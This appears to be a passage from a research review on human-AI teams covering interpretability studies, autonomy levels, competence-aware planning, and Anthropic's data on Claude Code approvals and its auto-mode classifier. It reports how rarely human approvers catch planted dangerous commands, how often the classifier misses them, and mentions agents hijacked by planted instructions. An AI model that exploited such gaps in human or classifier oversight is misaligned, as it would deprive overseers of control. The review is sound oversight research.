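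The network scored significantly higher than every tree version in the kitchen with the barrier, and higher than all but the editable tree in the optional kitchen. But it had already done better with the simulated partners from training, averaging 403 points in the barrier kitchen and 295 in the optional one, while the trees averaged 315 and 171. The comparison therefore shows how much performance was lost by making policies readable with this training method, but not that readability itself harms a team. Two hand-written policies that shared ingredients scored 408 in the optional kitchen, far more than any of the human teams.

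### Rules that people can read but not check

Temporal logic offers another kind of readable description. It consists of exact rules about what must happen and when. A rule for the delivery robot could be

$$G_{[0,20]}(\text{off the road}) \wedge F_{[0,30]}(\text{at the customer})$$

Here $G$ means "at every moment in this interval", $F$ means "at some moment in this interval", and $\wedge$ means "and". The rule requires the robot to stay off the road for the first 20 minutes and reach the customer within 30. A trip over the footbridge satisfies the rule, but so does waiting until minute 21 and then crossing the icy road. A dispatcher who considers only the footbridge will approve a rule that allows an accident.

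In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) found 25 papers that claimed signal temporal logic specifications were interpretable. None had tested the claim on anyone other than their own authors. Siu, Leahy and Mann then asked 62 people to judge specifications for a robot team that had to fetch a flag and avoid stationary opponents in a simple game of capture the flag. A specification was valid only if every plan that satisfied it would win. Participants could answer that it was valid, that no plan could satisfy it, or that some permitted plan would lose. Each participant judged 30 of 60 cases, presented as formulas, indented English text or decision trees.

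Average accuracy was 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing among three answers would give 33%, but half of the 60 specifications were valid, so always answering "valid" would give about 50%. Participants tended to answer "valid", and were usually right about valid specifications but usually wrong about those that allowed a loss, which a safety check is meant to catch. Neither English text nor trees significantly improved accuracy, although people preferred the text.

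Participants' confidence barely predicted their accuracy. They were about a tenth of a standard deviation more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. The 13 who knew formal methods (mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems) were highly confident either way. Accuracy rose only weakly with familiarity (a correlation of 0.28).

More practice with the notation might have helped the participants. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) studied students and researchers who had learned a related logic, and they did better. But part of that study asked whether one given sequence of events satisfied a formula, which is easier than considering every sequence the formula permits. The trained people also had several common misconceptions, such as ignoring a "finally" or "always" in a formula.

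Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in a follow-up also titled *STL*, tried to improve accuracy by making people work through examples. Participants in two groups had to draw three winning routes that obeyed the specification before answering "valid", or one losing route that obeyed it before answering "invalid". One of these groups received feedback on whether its routes obeyed the specification. This time there were only two possible answers, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

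| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No routes required | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Routes without feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Routes with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy were not significant, even though drawing routes roughly doubled the time participants took. The figures leave out eight people who gave up. When a specification was invalid, wrong answers were more likely than right ones to come with routes that obeyed it. The participants who gave these wrong answers understood the specification and found some winning routes, but missed the losing one. One participant took a better approach by imagining that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught.

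Software can check whether a policy obeys a rule even if people can't read the rule, but only a person can judge whether the rule captures what people want. Most participants in both experiments had little training and took part in a single session, so specialists with long practice might do better. The results still count against the claim that a policy is interpretable just because it is written in logic.

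### Single decisions and longer tasks

Far more experiments have tested explanations on one-off decisions than on shared sequential tasks. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. On average, the two together performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

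Explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. The combination scored 0.25 standard deviations below the better of the two working alone in the 142 results where people received explanations, and 0.21 below in the 228 where they did not. Combinations did better than either alone when people were stronger at the task, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger. In one experiment, people correctly classified 81% of bird images, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. When the same researchers asked people to spot fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the combination 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to follow the AI, a skill that calibrated trust depends on.

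Of the 370 results, 336 came from decision tasks like these, in which people picked from a set of options or gave a number. The other 34 came from creation tasks, such as writing a summary. In a typical decision task, the person sees the AI's answer and makes the final choice, but the AI does not act alongside them. The analysis also excluded tasks that either the person or the machine could not do alone, so it would have excluded the Minecraft house task, because the machine could not build.

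The meta-analysis is strong evidence that adding explanations to advice does not reliably improve decisions, but only indirect evidence about teams that act together. Even for advice, it compares experiments that differed in many other ways. An average effect near zero could also result from explanations helping in some tasks and doing harm in others.

Recent experiments with sequential tasks have had broadly similar results. *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Fernandes and Sardinha, 2026) tested a machine that had learned to play Overcooked by choosing among 12 subtasks, such as picking up an onion, so it could report its actual choice of subtask without a separate explanation method. Thirty-eight people played four sessions each and received these reports as text, as speech or not at all. Performance did not differ significantly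 between the conditions, though people who received explanations tended to improve faster. With about a dozen people in each condition, the study could have missed a moderate benefit.

Speech made people feel less of a bond with the machine, while text did not. Fernandes and Sardinha suggest that a speaking machine leads people to expect a real partner. The machine in this study chose its subtask again at every step and could abandon a plan it had just announced. *Gap the (Theory of) Mind* (2025) found that sharing beliefs about teammates' goals improved people's view of the collaboration but not the team's performance. Explanations thus often improve people's opinions without improving results, but they don't reliably improve opinions either.

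Some results are more favourable. Fernandes and Sardinha cite an experiment by Wang and colleagues in which people playing Overcooked with an opaque machine coordinated better when they were shown a separate model's predictions of its next moves. They also cite work by Mercado and colleagues, who found that people managing unmanned vehicles trusted a more transparent assistant more and performed better with it.

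### Bad timing, reading costs and the wrong question

Bad timing can explain why a message distracts someone, but it is a poor explanation for two of the disappointing results. Eight graduate students who tried an early version of the talking cook had trouble following messages that arrived at every step, so Fernandes and Sardinha limited the messages to moments that mattered for coordination. Performance still did not improve significantly. In the 2024 kitchen study, people saw the tree between rounds, when they had nothing else to do, and it still brought no benefit.

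There is better evidence that explanations take too much effort to read. In Minecraft, novices benefited from a few words of explanation but not from a decision tree, and experts were slower when given more information. Fernando and colleagues propose, but have not tested, short summaries when a person's workload is high and simpler explanations that emphasise the goal when the task is unfamiliar. Making an explanation easier to take in helps only if it changes what someone does. Spoken explanations leave a cook's eyes free, but they did not significantly improve scores.

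The most convincing objection is that many explanations give people information they don't need. Someone building a house needs to know what the machine is fetching so they can fetch something else. A status line provides that, whereas a tree mainly adds why the machine chose it. The predictions in Wang and colleagues' experiment also showed people what was coming next. *Model Cards for AI Teammates* (2025), which compares ways to introduce people to a machine before a surveillance game, includes a quiz with similarly practical questions. One is whether the machine will turn aside for nearby targets on its way to an area the person has sent it to, and a person who knows this can give better orders.

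The same objection applies to formal specifications. Someone approving a rule needs to know the worst thing it permits, but has to work that out from the formula. Hurley and colleagues suggest that software could find borderline cases and show them to the reviewer. Siu and colleagues suggest showing example runs beside each specification, and asking people which of several specifications is valid instead of whether a particular one is. Neither group tested these ideas in its study.

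After a failed experiment, researchers can always claim that the explanation answered the wrong question. In a fair test, they would name in advance the decision the explanation should change, then measure understanding, that decision and the team's result in the same people. The experiments on robots that report their own confidence came close, because the reports addressed a specific decision, whether to drive or let the robot drive. But operators followed even random reports, so an explanation that answers the right question can do more damage when it is wrong.

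## How much autonomy a machine should have and who should change it

A machine's level of autonomy is how far it may act without a person doing, approving or watching the action. For example, an operator whose robot reports "very bad" confidence can drive it by hand, let it drive only while someone watches, or let it drive on its own. Designers can fix the level in advance, the operator can change it during the job, or the machine can change it on its own initiative.

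### One scale or four

The best-known scale of machine autonomy comes from a report on remotely controlled underwater vehicles, *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978). Its ten levels run from the person doing everything to the computer doing everything. In between, the computer might offer options, or pick one and carry it out unless the person vetoes it. Sheridan and Verplank also distinguished sharing control from trading it. A dispatcher and a robot share control if the dispatcher steers while the robot brakes for obstacles, and trade it if one hands the whole job to the other.

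*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) grades the level of automation separately for four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. At the kerb, the delivery robot reads its thermometer, infers whether there is ice, chooses between the road and the footbridge, and drives. One robot might infer the ice itself but leave the route to the dispatcher. Another might need the dispatcher to report ice but choose the route alone. A single scale would hide this difference, because neither robot is simply more autonomous than the other.

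Some engineers have found levels of automation of little use in practice. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, cite a report for the US aviation regulator on airlines that had defined a strict hierarchy of cockpit automation levels. Several gave it up because pilots switch the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other functions on and off independently. Jamieson also attended a workshop on oil drilling where a speaker asked whether anyone found levels useful, and nobody did. The car industry's standard levels leave out automatic emergency braking, although it takes control from the driver. These are good reasons not to assign a single level to a whole machine, but for a single action, such as crossing a road, it is still clear whether the robot has to ask first.

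### Who changes the level

Designers have traditionally fixed a machine's level of autonomy in advance. According to *What to Automate* (2013), this practice caused many of the cases in which automation unexpectedly reduced efficiency, performance or safety. For example, a robot that always has to ask the dispatcher wastes the dispatcher's time on dry days, but it gets stuck on icy days if it never asks.

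The alternative is to change the level of autonomy during operation. *Human automation interaction research* (2013) describes adaptive automation as assigning functions to the person or the machine in real time, to manage workload and improve performance. Autonomy is adaptive in the strict sense if the machine initiates the change, and adaptable if the person does.

With adaptable autonomy, a dispatcher has to notice that the level of autonomy needs to change, often just when four robots need attention. Adaptive autonomy avoids this extra work, but the dispatcher may not realise that the robot has stopped asking for permission. One compromise is for the machine to propose a higher level of autonomy and a person to approve it.

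### Competence-aware systems

Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems*, designed a planning method that works this way. It combines three models:

- **The domain model** describes the task as a Markov decision process in which the machine tries to reach a goal at the lowest expected cost.
- **The autonomy model** lists the levels of autonomy, which of them are permitted for each action in each state, and what it costs to operate at each level.
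- **The human-feedback model** covers how a person may respond, how likely each response is, how much the person's involvement costs, and where the machine ends up if the person takes over.

The machine does not know in advance how the person will respond, so it estimates this from experience. The main version has four levels, which would work as follows for the delivery robot at the kerb.

| Level | What happens | Feedback |
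|---|---|---|
| 0, no autonomy | The dispatcher steers the robot across | None |
| 1, verified | The robot asks and waits for an answer | Approval or disapproval |
| 2, supervised | The robot crosses while the dispatcher watches | Override or no override |
| 3, unsupervised | The robot crosses alone | None |

In each state, a competence-aware system picks both an action and a level of autonomy, such as "cross, after asking" or "take the footbridge, unsupervised", whereas an ordinary policy picks only an action. The state also records the level the system has just used, since switching levels may carry a penalty. The system solves this larger planning problem, leaving out every pair of action and level that the autonomy model does not permit.

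The level affects the transition probabilities. If $T(s,a,s')$ is the usual probability of reaching state $s'$, and the person approves with probability $\lambda_+$ and disapproves with probability $\lambda_-$, then at level 1 the probability becomes

$$\lambda_+\,T(s,a,s') + \lambda_-\,[s'=s]$$

where the bracket equals 1 if the machine stays where it is and 0 otherwise. Suppose the dispatcher approves 90% of requests and 95% of crossings succeed. After one request, the robot is across with probability 85.5%, stuck with probability 4.5% and still at the kerb with probability 10%. At level 2, an override takes the place of disapproval, and the robot ends up wherever the dispatcher steers it.

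Multiplying the two probabilities assumes that, given what the robot knows about the situation, the dispatcher's answer is unrelated to whether this particular crossing would fail. That assumption is wrong when the dispatcher spots a patch of ice that the robot can't see, and noticing such hazards is one of the main reasons to ask a person.

### Permission to try a higher level

A machine that has only asked for approval has no data on how people would respond if it acted under supervision. Reinforcement learning systems usually get such data by trying the action. Basich and colleagues instead use gated exploration, in which the machine needs a person's permission before it tries a level of autonomy it isn't yet allowed to use. It considers only neighbouring levels and is more likely to try those with lower expected cost. A robot at level 1 would therefore have to ask to cross under supervision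 before it could ask to cross alone.

Designers have to choose the initial permissions. If these are too strict, the machine may be unable to reach the best level of autonomy, and if they are too loose, it learns more slowly and may act at levels nobody wants. Basich and colleagues recommend strict permissions where failure would have serious consequences and looser ones elsewhere. Sometimes a machine can't safely stop to ask for approval. In their second test domain, a self-driving car passes a parked vehicle by moving into the oncoming lane. The car can ask for approval or hand over control before it pulls out, but waiting for an answer in the oncoming lane would be dangerous, so only supervised driving and manual control are permitted there.

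Basich and colleagues prove that such a machine will eventually use the most efficient level in every situation, whatever its initial estimates of the person's responses. The proof assumes that the machine keeps encountering every situation and that the person is willing to permit each level from the starting level to the most efficient one. It also assumes that the person answers the same question the same way nearly every time, and that the probabilities of the different answers don't drift. Basich and colleagues acknowledge that people will change their answers as they get to know a machine, but expect the answers to settle if its abilities stay the same.

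The framework defines competence as the level of autonomy that would be optimal if the machine knew exactly how the person responds. Basich and colleagues emphasise that this describes the person and machine together. If a dispatcher wrongly believes that the robot can't handle crossings and never permits it to cross alone, the robot's competence in this sense is low, however well it drives. Convergence therefore means that the machine has adapted to its supervisor, whose judgement may be wrong.

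### Results on a simulated campus

In the main test, a delivery robot had to cross roads and pass through doors on a campus. It could detect how much traffic there was, but not which crossings had poor visibility. It could also detect whether a door was blue, green or red, but the colours meant different things in different buildings. At first, the robot could act alone where there were no obstacles, but had to ask for approval or hand over control at crossings and doors. The table shows the percentage of actions at each level of autonomy when the robot repeated the same delivery.

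| Level | Episode 0 | Episode 25 | Episode 100 | Episode 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual control | 12.5% | 25% | 18.2% | 12.5% |
| Approval first | 45.8% | 12.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Supervised | 0% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Unsupervised | 41.7% | 12.5% | 81.8% | 87.5% |

After 25 delivery episodes, the robot did half of its actions under supervision and fewer alone than at the start. By episode 150 it had stopped asking, but it still handed one action in eight to a person. Basich and colleagues attribute the disappearance of the two middle levels to the costs in this task and do not expect it in general.

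The robot needed about 275 feedback signals to learn, fewer than two per delivery on average. By then it was using the most efficient level of autonomy in almost all the states it could still reach, but in only about 90% of all states, because it no longer visited the others. When each delivery had a random start and destination, the robot needed about 375 signals and 450 episodes to do nearly as well across the whole campus. The car needed fewer than 60 signals to reach almost 90%.

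Both domains were simulated, and Basich and colleagues list experiments with people as future work. They scored the robot by comparing its choices with the best ones for a supervisor whose response probabilities were known exactly. This comparison would be impossible with a real dispatcher, whose probabilities nobody could know exactly. The results show that the method learns quickly from a consistent supervisor, but they provide no evidence that real supervisors are consistent.

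A careful supervisor can still seem inconsistent to a machine. In one of Basich and colleagues' examples, a robot can push doors open but not pull them, and can't tell the two kinds apart. The supervisor's correct answers therefore appear random, and the robot settles on a low level of autonomy for all doors. A follow-up, *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020), has the robot treat apparent randomness as a sign that it may be missing a relevant feature. If a person approves half of its requests to open a door, the robot searches its unused sensor data for a feature that separates the approved requests from the rejected ones. It might find that the person approves every light door and rejects every heavy one. In another simulated delivery task, this version found the missing features and operated at lower cost. However, it can find only features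 that its sensors record, and a distracted supervisor's answers would also look random.

### When a question is worth a minute

Suppose the delivery robot can ask the dispatcher before it crosses the dry road. Asking takes 1 minute. The dispatcher recognises a share $c$ of the crossings that would fail and stops them, and the robot then takes the footbridge. As before, a successful crossing takes 2 minutes, a failed one 62 and the footbridge 6, and 5% of crossings fail. The expected time with asking is

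$$1 + 0.95 \times 2 + 0.05\,\big[\,6c + 62(1-c)\,\big] = 6 - 2.8c$$

Crossing without asking takes 5 minutes on average. With asking, the trip would take 3.2 minutes if the dispatcher were perfect and 6 if the dispatcher approved everything, so asking is better only if $c$ exceeds $1/2.8$, or about 36%.

The threshold depends on the risk, because the risk determines what the robot would do without asking.

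| Risk of getting stuck | Best choice without asking | Expected time when asking | Share of failures the dispatcher must catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Cross, 2.6 minutes | $3.6 - 0.56c$ | Asking never pays |
| 5% | Cross, 5 minutes | $6 - 2.8c$ | 36% |
| 6.7% | Either, 6 minutes | $7 - 3.73c$ | 27% |
| 10% | Footbridge, 6 minutes | $9 - 5.6c$ | 54% |
| 20% | Footbridge, 6 minutes | $15 - 11.2c$ | 80% |

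A robot can therefore make the best use of a mediocre supervisor by asking for help when its own options are nearly equal. Asking gains too little on a very safe road, and on a very dangerous one the robot does better to take the footbridge than to rely on the supervisor to spot failures. The robot has to estimate its own risk to tell these cases apart, so a poor estimate makes it ask at the wrong times.

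These figures hold only if the dispatcher never stops a crossing that would have succeeded. Each such mistake wastes 4 minutes, so wrongly stopping a share $f$ of the good crossings raises the expected time at a 5% risk by $3.8f$ minutes. A dispatcher who catches 60% of failures but also stops 20% of good crossings brings the average to 5.08 minutes, slightly longer than without asking.

### Whether supervisors notice failures

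*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) gives reasons to doubt that people supervise machines well. Designers automate what they can and leave people to monitor the automation and take over when it fails. But people are bad at watching a process in which almost nothing happens, and they lose skills they no longer practise. The failures they must handle may also be the hardest cases, which require more skill than routine work.

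Loss of skill can make automation look better than it is. In the earlier example, the dispatcher could steer the robot across 99% of the time, so letting it cross alone was better if it succeeded more than 89% of the time. If the dispatcher's success rate drops to 93% from lack of practice, that threshold falls to 83%. A robot that succeeds 85% of the time would then seem good enough to cross alone, but only because the dispatcher has become worse.

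A 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments tested whether more automation improves performance in normal operation but worsens it when the automation fails. This pattern is called the lumberjack effect because taller trees fall farther. The analysis ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation and correlated the ranks with the results, on a scale from −1 to 1. More automation went with better routine performance (0.51 on average) and with worse performance when people had to take over after a breakdown (−0.34). It also went with somewhat lower workload (−0.24) and poorer situation awareness (−0.29).

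The harm seemed greatest when the machine went from analysing information to choosing actions. In the two experiments that compared these and measured performance after a breakdown, this shift had an average correlation of −0.90 with that performance. With only two experiments, the figure is weak support for keeping people involved in choosing actions.

Jamieson and Skraaning object that the 18 experiments provide little evidence about complex workplaces. Only four had participants who were not students, and only one of those, with air traffic controllers, measured performance after a breakdown. It found no effect. In Jamieson and Skraaning's own data from licensed nuclear plant operators, automation had no effect on routine performance or workload, and situation awareness was better with more automation. Their later paper, *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*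 (2020), reported no trade-off in a test with expert operators in a full-scale simulator. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, three of whom had worked on the meta-analysis, replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the experiment had not properly tested the prediction.

The critics are right that a student with a few hours' training is a poor stand-in for a nuclear plant operator. But there are only a handful of expert studies, and most did not measure what happens after a breakdown, so they cannot show that experts are immune. The student experiments may be reasonably relevant to a dispatcher with a few delivery robots, whose job is much simpler than running a reactor.

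Research on driving suggests that the effect of automation on drivers' awareness depends largely on what they do with the attention it frees. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review, reports that drivers who do other tasks are less aware of the situation with either system than when driving manually. Adaptive cruise control controls speed but still requires the driver to watch the road, while highly automated driving makes it possible to look away. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, describe mixed findings on partial automation. Some experiments found that drivers looked away from the road much more, and others did not. Automation therefore does not inevitably cause drivers to miss problems, but a system that relies on the driver to step in needs some way to keep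 that driver watching.

### Levels for software agents

Recent proposals adapt levels of autonomy to agents built on language models. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) summarises several of them. Feng, McDonald and Zhang define five levels by the user's role, from operator to observer. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate an agent on autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality, so a narrow but independent agent is not treated as equivalent to a powerful one. Morris and colleagues treat autonomy as a choice people make when they deploy a model, separate from the model's ability. Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents, because risk rises with autonomy.

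Anthropic's usage data support the view that autonomy is not a fixed property of a model. The company studied Claude Code, its agent for writing software, which edits files and runs commands on the user's computer. At the time, users had to approve each action unless they changed the settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and those with about 750 did so in over 40%. The more experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the time from when the agent starts work until it stops.)

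Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to watching and stepping in, which in a competence-aware system would be a move from level 1 towards level 2. This is plausible, but other explanations are possible. Experienced users may give the agent harder tasks, which need more correction, and people who distrusted the agent may have stopped using it before they reached 750 sessions. The interruption rate also doesn't measure how many errors people missed.

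The agent can also limit its own autonomy by stopping to ask the user questions. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. In 35% of these stops, it offered the user a choice between approaches, much like asking when two routes are almost equally good. Anthropic cautions that the agent may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

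### Approving one command after another

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) provides a direct estimate of how often people catch dangerous actions. In the study, 1,053 hired professional testers did coding work with the agent. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. The testers did not know what the study was measuring, and approving the command had no effect. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command.

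The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so this compares different people. Those who got through 50 requests may have been hastier from the start, though fatigue is also an obvious explanation.

All these rates are far below the 36% at which asking starts to shorten the average trip on the dry road. With a dispatcher who caught 13.6% of failures, the trip would average 5.6 minutes, compared with 5 without asking. The comparison is only illustrative, because dangerous commands and icy kerbs are different hazards. The testers' mistakes also had no consequences for them in the test environment, and people may take more care with their own files.

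Asking a person to check commands can be worthwhile even if they catch few of the dangerous ones, provided that errors take far longer to repair than requests take to answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a request takes 5 seconds to answer, one command in 1,000 is dangerous, and each dangerous command that runs causes damage that takes 20 hours to repair. The expected loss without checks is then 72 seconds per command. Asking is justified if the person catches 13.6% of dangerous commands, because that saves almost 10 seconds per command, but not if they catch only 5%, because that saves less than 4.

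Anthropic tested an alternative called auto mode, in which a separate classifier checks each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. The classifier blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. People caught only 6 of the 116 it missed. In the invented example, adding a human check to every command would therefore save another 0.4 seconds per command but take 5 seconds. These figures leave out the safe commands that either check would block by mistake.

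In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on most of its plans for individuals and teams. The agent's autonomy in this mode is both adaptable, because users can switch modes with a keystroke, and adaptive, because the agent goes back to asking for approval after the classifier blocks it three times in a row or twenty times in a session. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

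Other figures from the company show that users approve 97% of requests to run a single command but reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents. Most commands are probably safe, so the high approval rate does not prove that users are careless. Still, given the difference, it seems sensible to ask people about whole subtasks, where they have something to judge, rather than about every step.

The proof for competence-aware systems requires a supervisor whose answers do not drift, but the testers caught fewer dangerous commands after many requests. A machine that learns from someone who approves almost everything will also learn that asking takes effort and rarely changes the outcome, so it will have reason to seek permission to act alone. The remaining safeguard is then the rule that a person must grant that permission, which works only if the person reads the request. Requests for a new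 level of autonomy are rare and more like a plan than a single command, so people may give them more thought.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and some of its evidence is weaker than the rest. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own modes, so the two groups may have been doing different work. In a test by an outside company, none of 720 attempts to hijack an agent with planted instructions succeeded against any of the three Claude models in auto mode. However, only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the latest models even without auto mode or other added safeguards, so that test could have shown at most a very small benefit from auto mode's classifier.

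The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in a post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agrees that asking people to approve every few steps does not produce safe behaviour, but notes that the classifier missed 11% of the dangerous commands. Willison also wants more independent evidence on planted instructions. For example, a software package might tell the agent to run an ordinary-looking installation command that actually steals data, and Willison doubts that any classifier could reliably recognise it. Willison prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. In the invented example, this would reduce the 20 hours of repairs without relying on a person or a classifier to catch the command.

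## A research line that built for all three properties

A machine has to plan in subtasks that a person can understand before it can ask that person about a whole subtask instead of a single command. Researchers at Auburn University built several machines that plan this way. Lyu's (2022) doctoral dissertation, *Towards Trustworthy Decision-Making in Human-Machine Symbiosis*, names robustness, interpretability and adaptive autonomy as the three obstacles to trustworthy sequential decisions and offers a framework for each.

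The frameworks correspond to three separate systems that Lyu and others had already published: PEORL (2018) for robustness, TDM (2021) for interpretability and PACMAN (2019) for human oversight. PEORL and PACMAN worked on small grids, TDM also played a video game from its screen, and only PACMAN took advice from a person. The work shows how a separate system can serve each aim, but not whether a single system could serve all three.

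### The loop the systems share

An expert first writes symbolic planning rules for the subtasks. For example, one rule might state that pushing a door opens it if the machine has already turned the knob. The machine then repeats three steps:

1. A planner searches the rules for a promising sequence of subtasks.
2. A learner practises each subtask by trial and error, using low-level actions such as single moves.
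3. The learned values go back to the planner, which looks for a sequence with a higher total than the last one.

The loop ends when the planner can't find a better sequence. Untried subtasks start with a very high value, so the planner tends to include them.

Suppose the delivery robot's rules list crossing the road as one subtask and the footbridge detour as three. A planner that prefers short plans would cross in all weather. If ice has raised the average crossing to 8 minutes, the learner will eventually assign crossing a value of −8. The planner then looks for a total above −8, finds the detour at −6 and keeps it because no other plan scores higher. The robot learns to avoid the icy crossing without an expert having to write a rule about ice, but only after getting stuck several times.

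### PEORL and the gaps in an expert's description

*PEORL* (Yang, Lyu and colleagues, 2018) uses this loop to correct a weakness of symbolic planning. An expert's description always leaves something out, so a planner that relies on it will keep making the same mistake.

PEORL's learner uses R-learning, a method that maximises the average reward per step instead of a discounted sum. For each subtask $a$ in situation $s$, it keeps a value $R(s,a)$, which guides its choices, and a gain reward $\rho(s,a)$, which it passes to the planner. When the subtask earns reward $r$ and leads to situation $s'$, the learner moves both numbers part of the way towards new targets:

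$$R(s,a) \leftarrow r - \rho(s,a) + \max_b R(s',b)$$

$$\rho(s,a) \leftarrow r + \max_b R(s',b) - \max_b R(s,b)$$

The second target is the reward plus the change in the machine's prospects. When the planner adds up the gain rewards along a plan, the changes cancel, leaving only the difference between the prospects at the end and at the start. So if two plans start in the same situation and end with nothing left to do, the one with the higher sum also has the higher total reward.

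Yang and colleagues left open whether this kind of learning always settles. In later papers, the group proves that if the loop settles, it ends with the best plan that the expert's symbols can express.

The first test was Taxi, a standard exercise in which a taxi on a 5-by-5 grid picks up a passenger and drives to a destination. The taxi loses 1 point for each move and 10 for a pick-up or drop-off in the wrong place, and it gains 20 for a correct drop-off. PEORL scored higher than an ordinary reinforcement learner and one with hand-written subtasks, partly because its rules prevented improper pick-ups. But a planner without learning scored highest, because the shortest route was also the best. PEORL explored longer routes for about 1,000 episodes before it returned to the shortest.

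In a second version, the drop-off earned 30 points if the taxi had passed through a particular square. Only PEORL discovered this. The expert's description did not mention the bonus, but it did include a symbol that recorded whether the taxi had visited that square. Without the symbol, the same drop-off would have earned sometimes 20 points and sometimes 30, and the planner could not have represented why. PEORL can therefore learn how much a condition is worth, but an expert must first suspect that the condition might matter and include a symbol for it.

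In the other test, Grid World, the machine had to reach a square behind a door. Its rules did not include the bumpers on the way, and it lost 15 or 30 points for hitting one. To open the door, it had to grab the knob and later push, each time with a force between 0 and 60. Only forces from 20 to 39 worked, and it lost 10 points for each failure. A machine that picked the force at random would fail about twice before each success, losing about 20 points on the knob and 20 on the push. PEORL learned to avoid the bumpers and open the door reliably. The planner without learning did worst because it kept taking the shortest route and failing at the door.

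That planner came first in one test and last in another, so the benefit of learning depends on how much the expert left out. PEORL also becomes robust only by encountering the gaps in its description. A planner that uses a robust Markov decision process would avoid a risky crossing from the first trip, but it would also take some needless detours. PEORL therefore suits a simulator, or a task where early failures do little harm, better than a robot that carries medicine.

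### TDM and its trust score

*SDRL* (symbolic deep reinforcement learning; Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) extended the loop to screen images by using neural networks to learn the subtasks. *TDM* (trustworthy decision-making; Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2021) presented much the same design as a way to increase people's trust. The same calculation, based on a measure of competence, produces an "extrinsic reward" for each subtask in the 2018 paper and a trust score in the 2021 paper.

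TDM starts from an ideal. Among all plans that are interpretable enough, the machine should choose the plan $\Pi$ whose subtasks have the highest average success rate:

$$\max_{\Pi} \frac{1}{|\Pi|} \sum_{o \in \Pi} \epsilon(o) \quad \text{subject to} \quad I(\Pi) > \delta$$

Here $\epsilon(o)$ is the success rate of subtask $o$, $I(\Pi)$ is the plan's interpretability and $\delta$ is the minimum acceptable level. $I$ is hypothetical because Lyu and colleagues consider interpretability hard to quantify. Instead of measuring it, they assume that any plan written in the expert's symbols is interpretable.

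The algorithm itself uses a different score. It calculates each subtask's success rate over the previous 100 episodes and converts it to a value:

$$f(\epsilon) = \begin{cases} r & \text{if } \epsilon \ge 0.9 \\ -\psi & \text{if } \epsilon < 0.9 \end{cases}$$

A subtask that succeeds at least 90% of the time keeps its reward $r$, and any other subtask gets a large penalty $\psi$. In the video-game test, $r$ was −10 and $\psi$ was 100, so a subtask with a 95% success rate was worth −10 and one with an 89% success rate was worth −100.

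Once learning has settled, the trust score ranks plans by the sum of these values. The table applies the video-game values to invented plans with seven subtasks, assuming failures are independent.

| Success rates of the seven subtasks | Sum of values | Chance that the whole plan succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| All 100% | −70 | 100% |
| All 95% | −70 | 70% |
| All 91% | −70 | 52% |
| Six at 100%, one at 89% | −160 | 89% |

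The third plan scores far better than the fourth, although it is much less likely to work. A sharp threshold is a reasonable way to make a planner give up on subtasks the learner can't master, which was its purpose in SDRL. But a person deciding whether to rely on a plan would find its chance of success more useful.

The trust score can also change when the machine's reliability does not. In another version of Taxi, the reward for dropping off the passenger fell by 5 points every 2,000 episodes, from 50 to 5, while a coupon elsewhere on the grid was always worth 10. Once the drop-off was worth 15 points, the policy with the highest reward was to collect the coupon and leave the passenger. TDM learned to do this, but ordinary Q-learning did not adapt. In SDRL's version of the test, PEORL kept delivering the passenger because its goal was fixed.

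The papers treat TDM's and SDRL's flexibility as an advantage, which it is if the reward includes everything that matters. A passenger would presumably prefer PEORL's taxi. The falling trust score is misleading, because the machine was still as able to drive to the destination as it had been before the fare fell.

### Seven readable steps in a video game

The hardest test was the first room of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the character has to fetch a key and then open a door. The key is worth 100 points and the door 300, and the task takes more than 200 low-level actions. Earlier deep-learning programs often scored nothing because they rarely reached a reward by chance.

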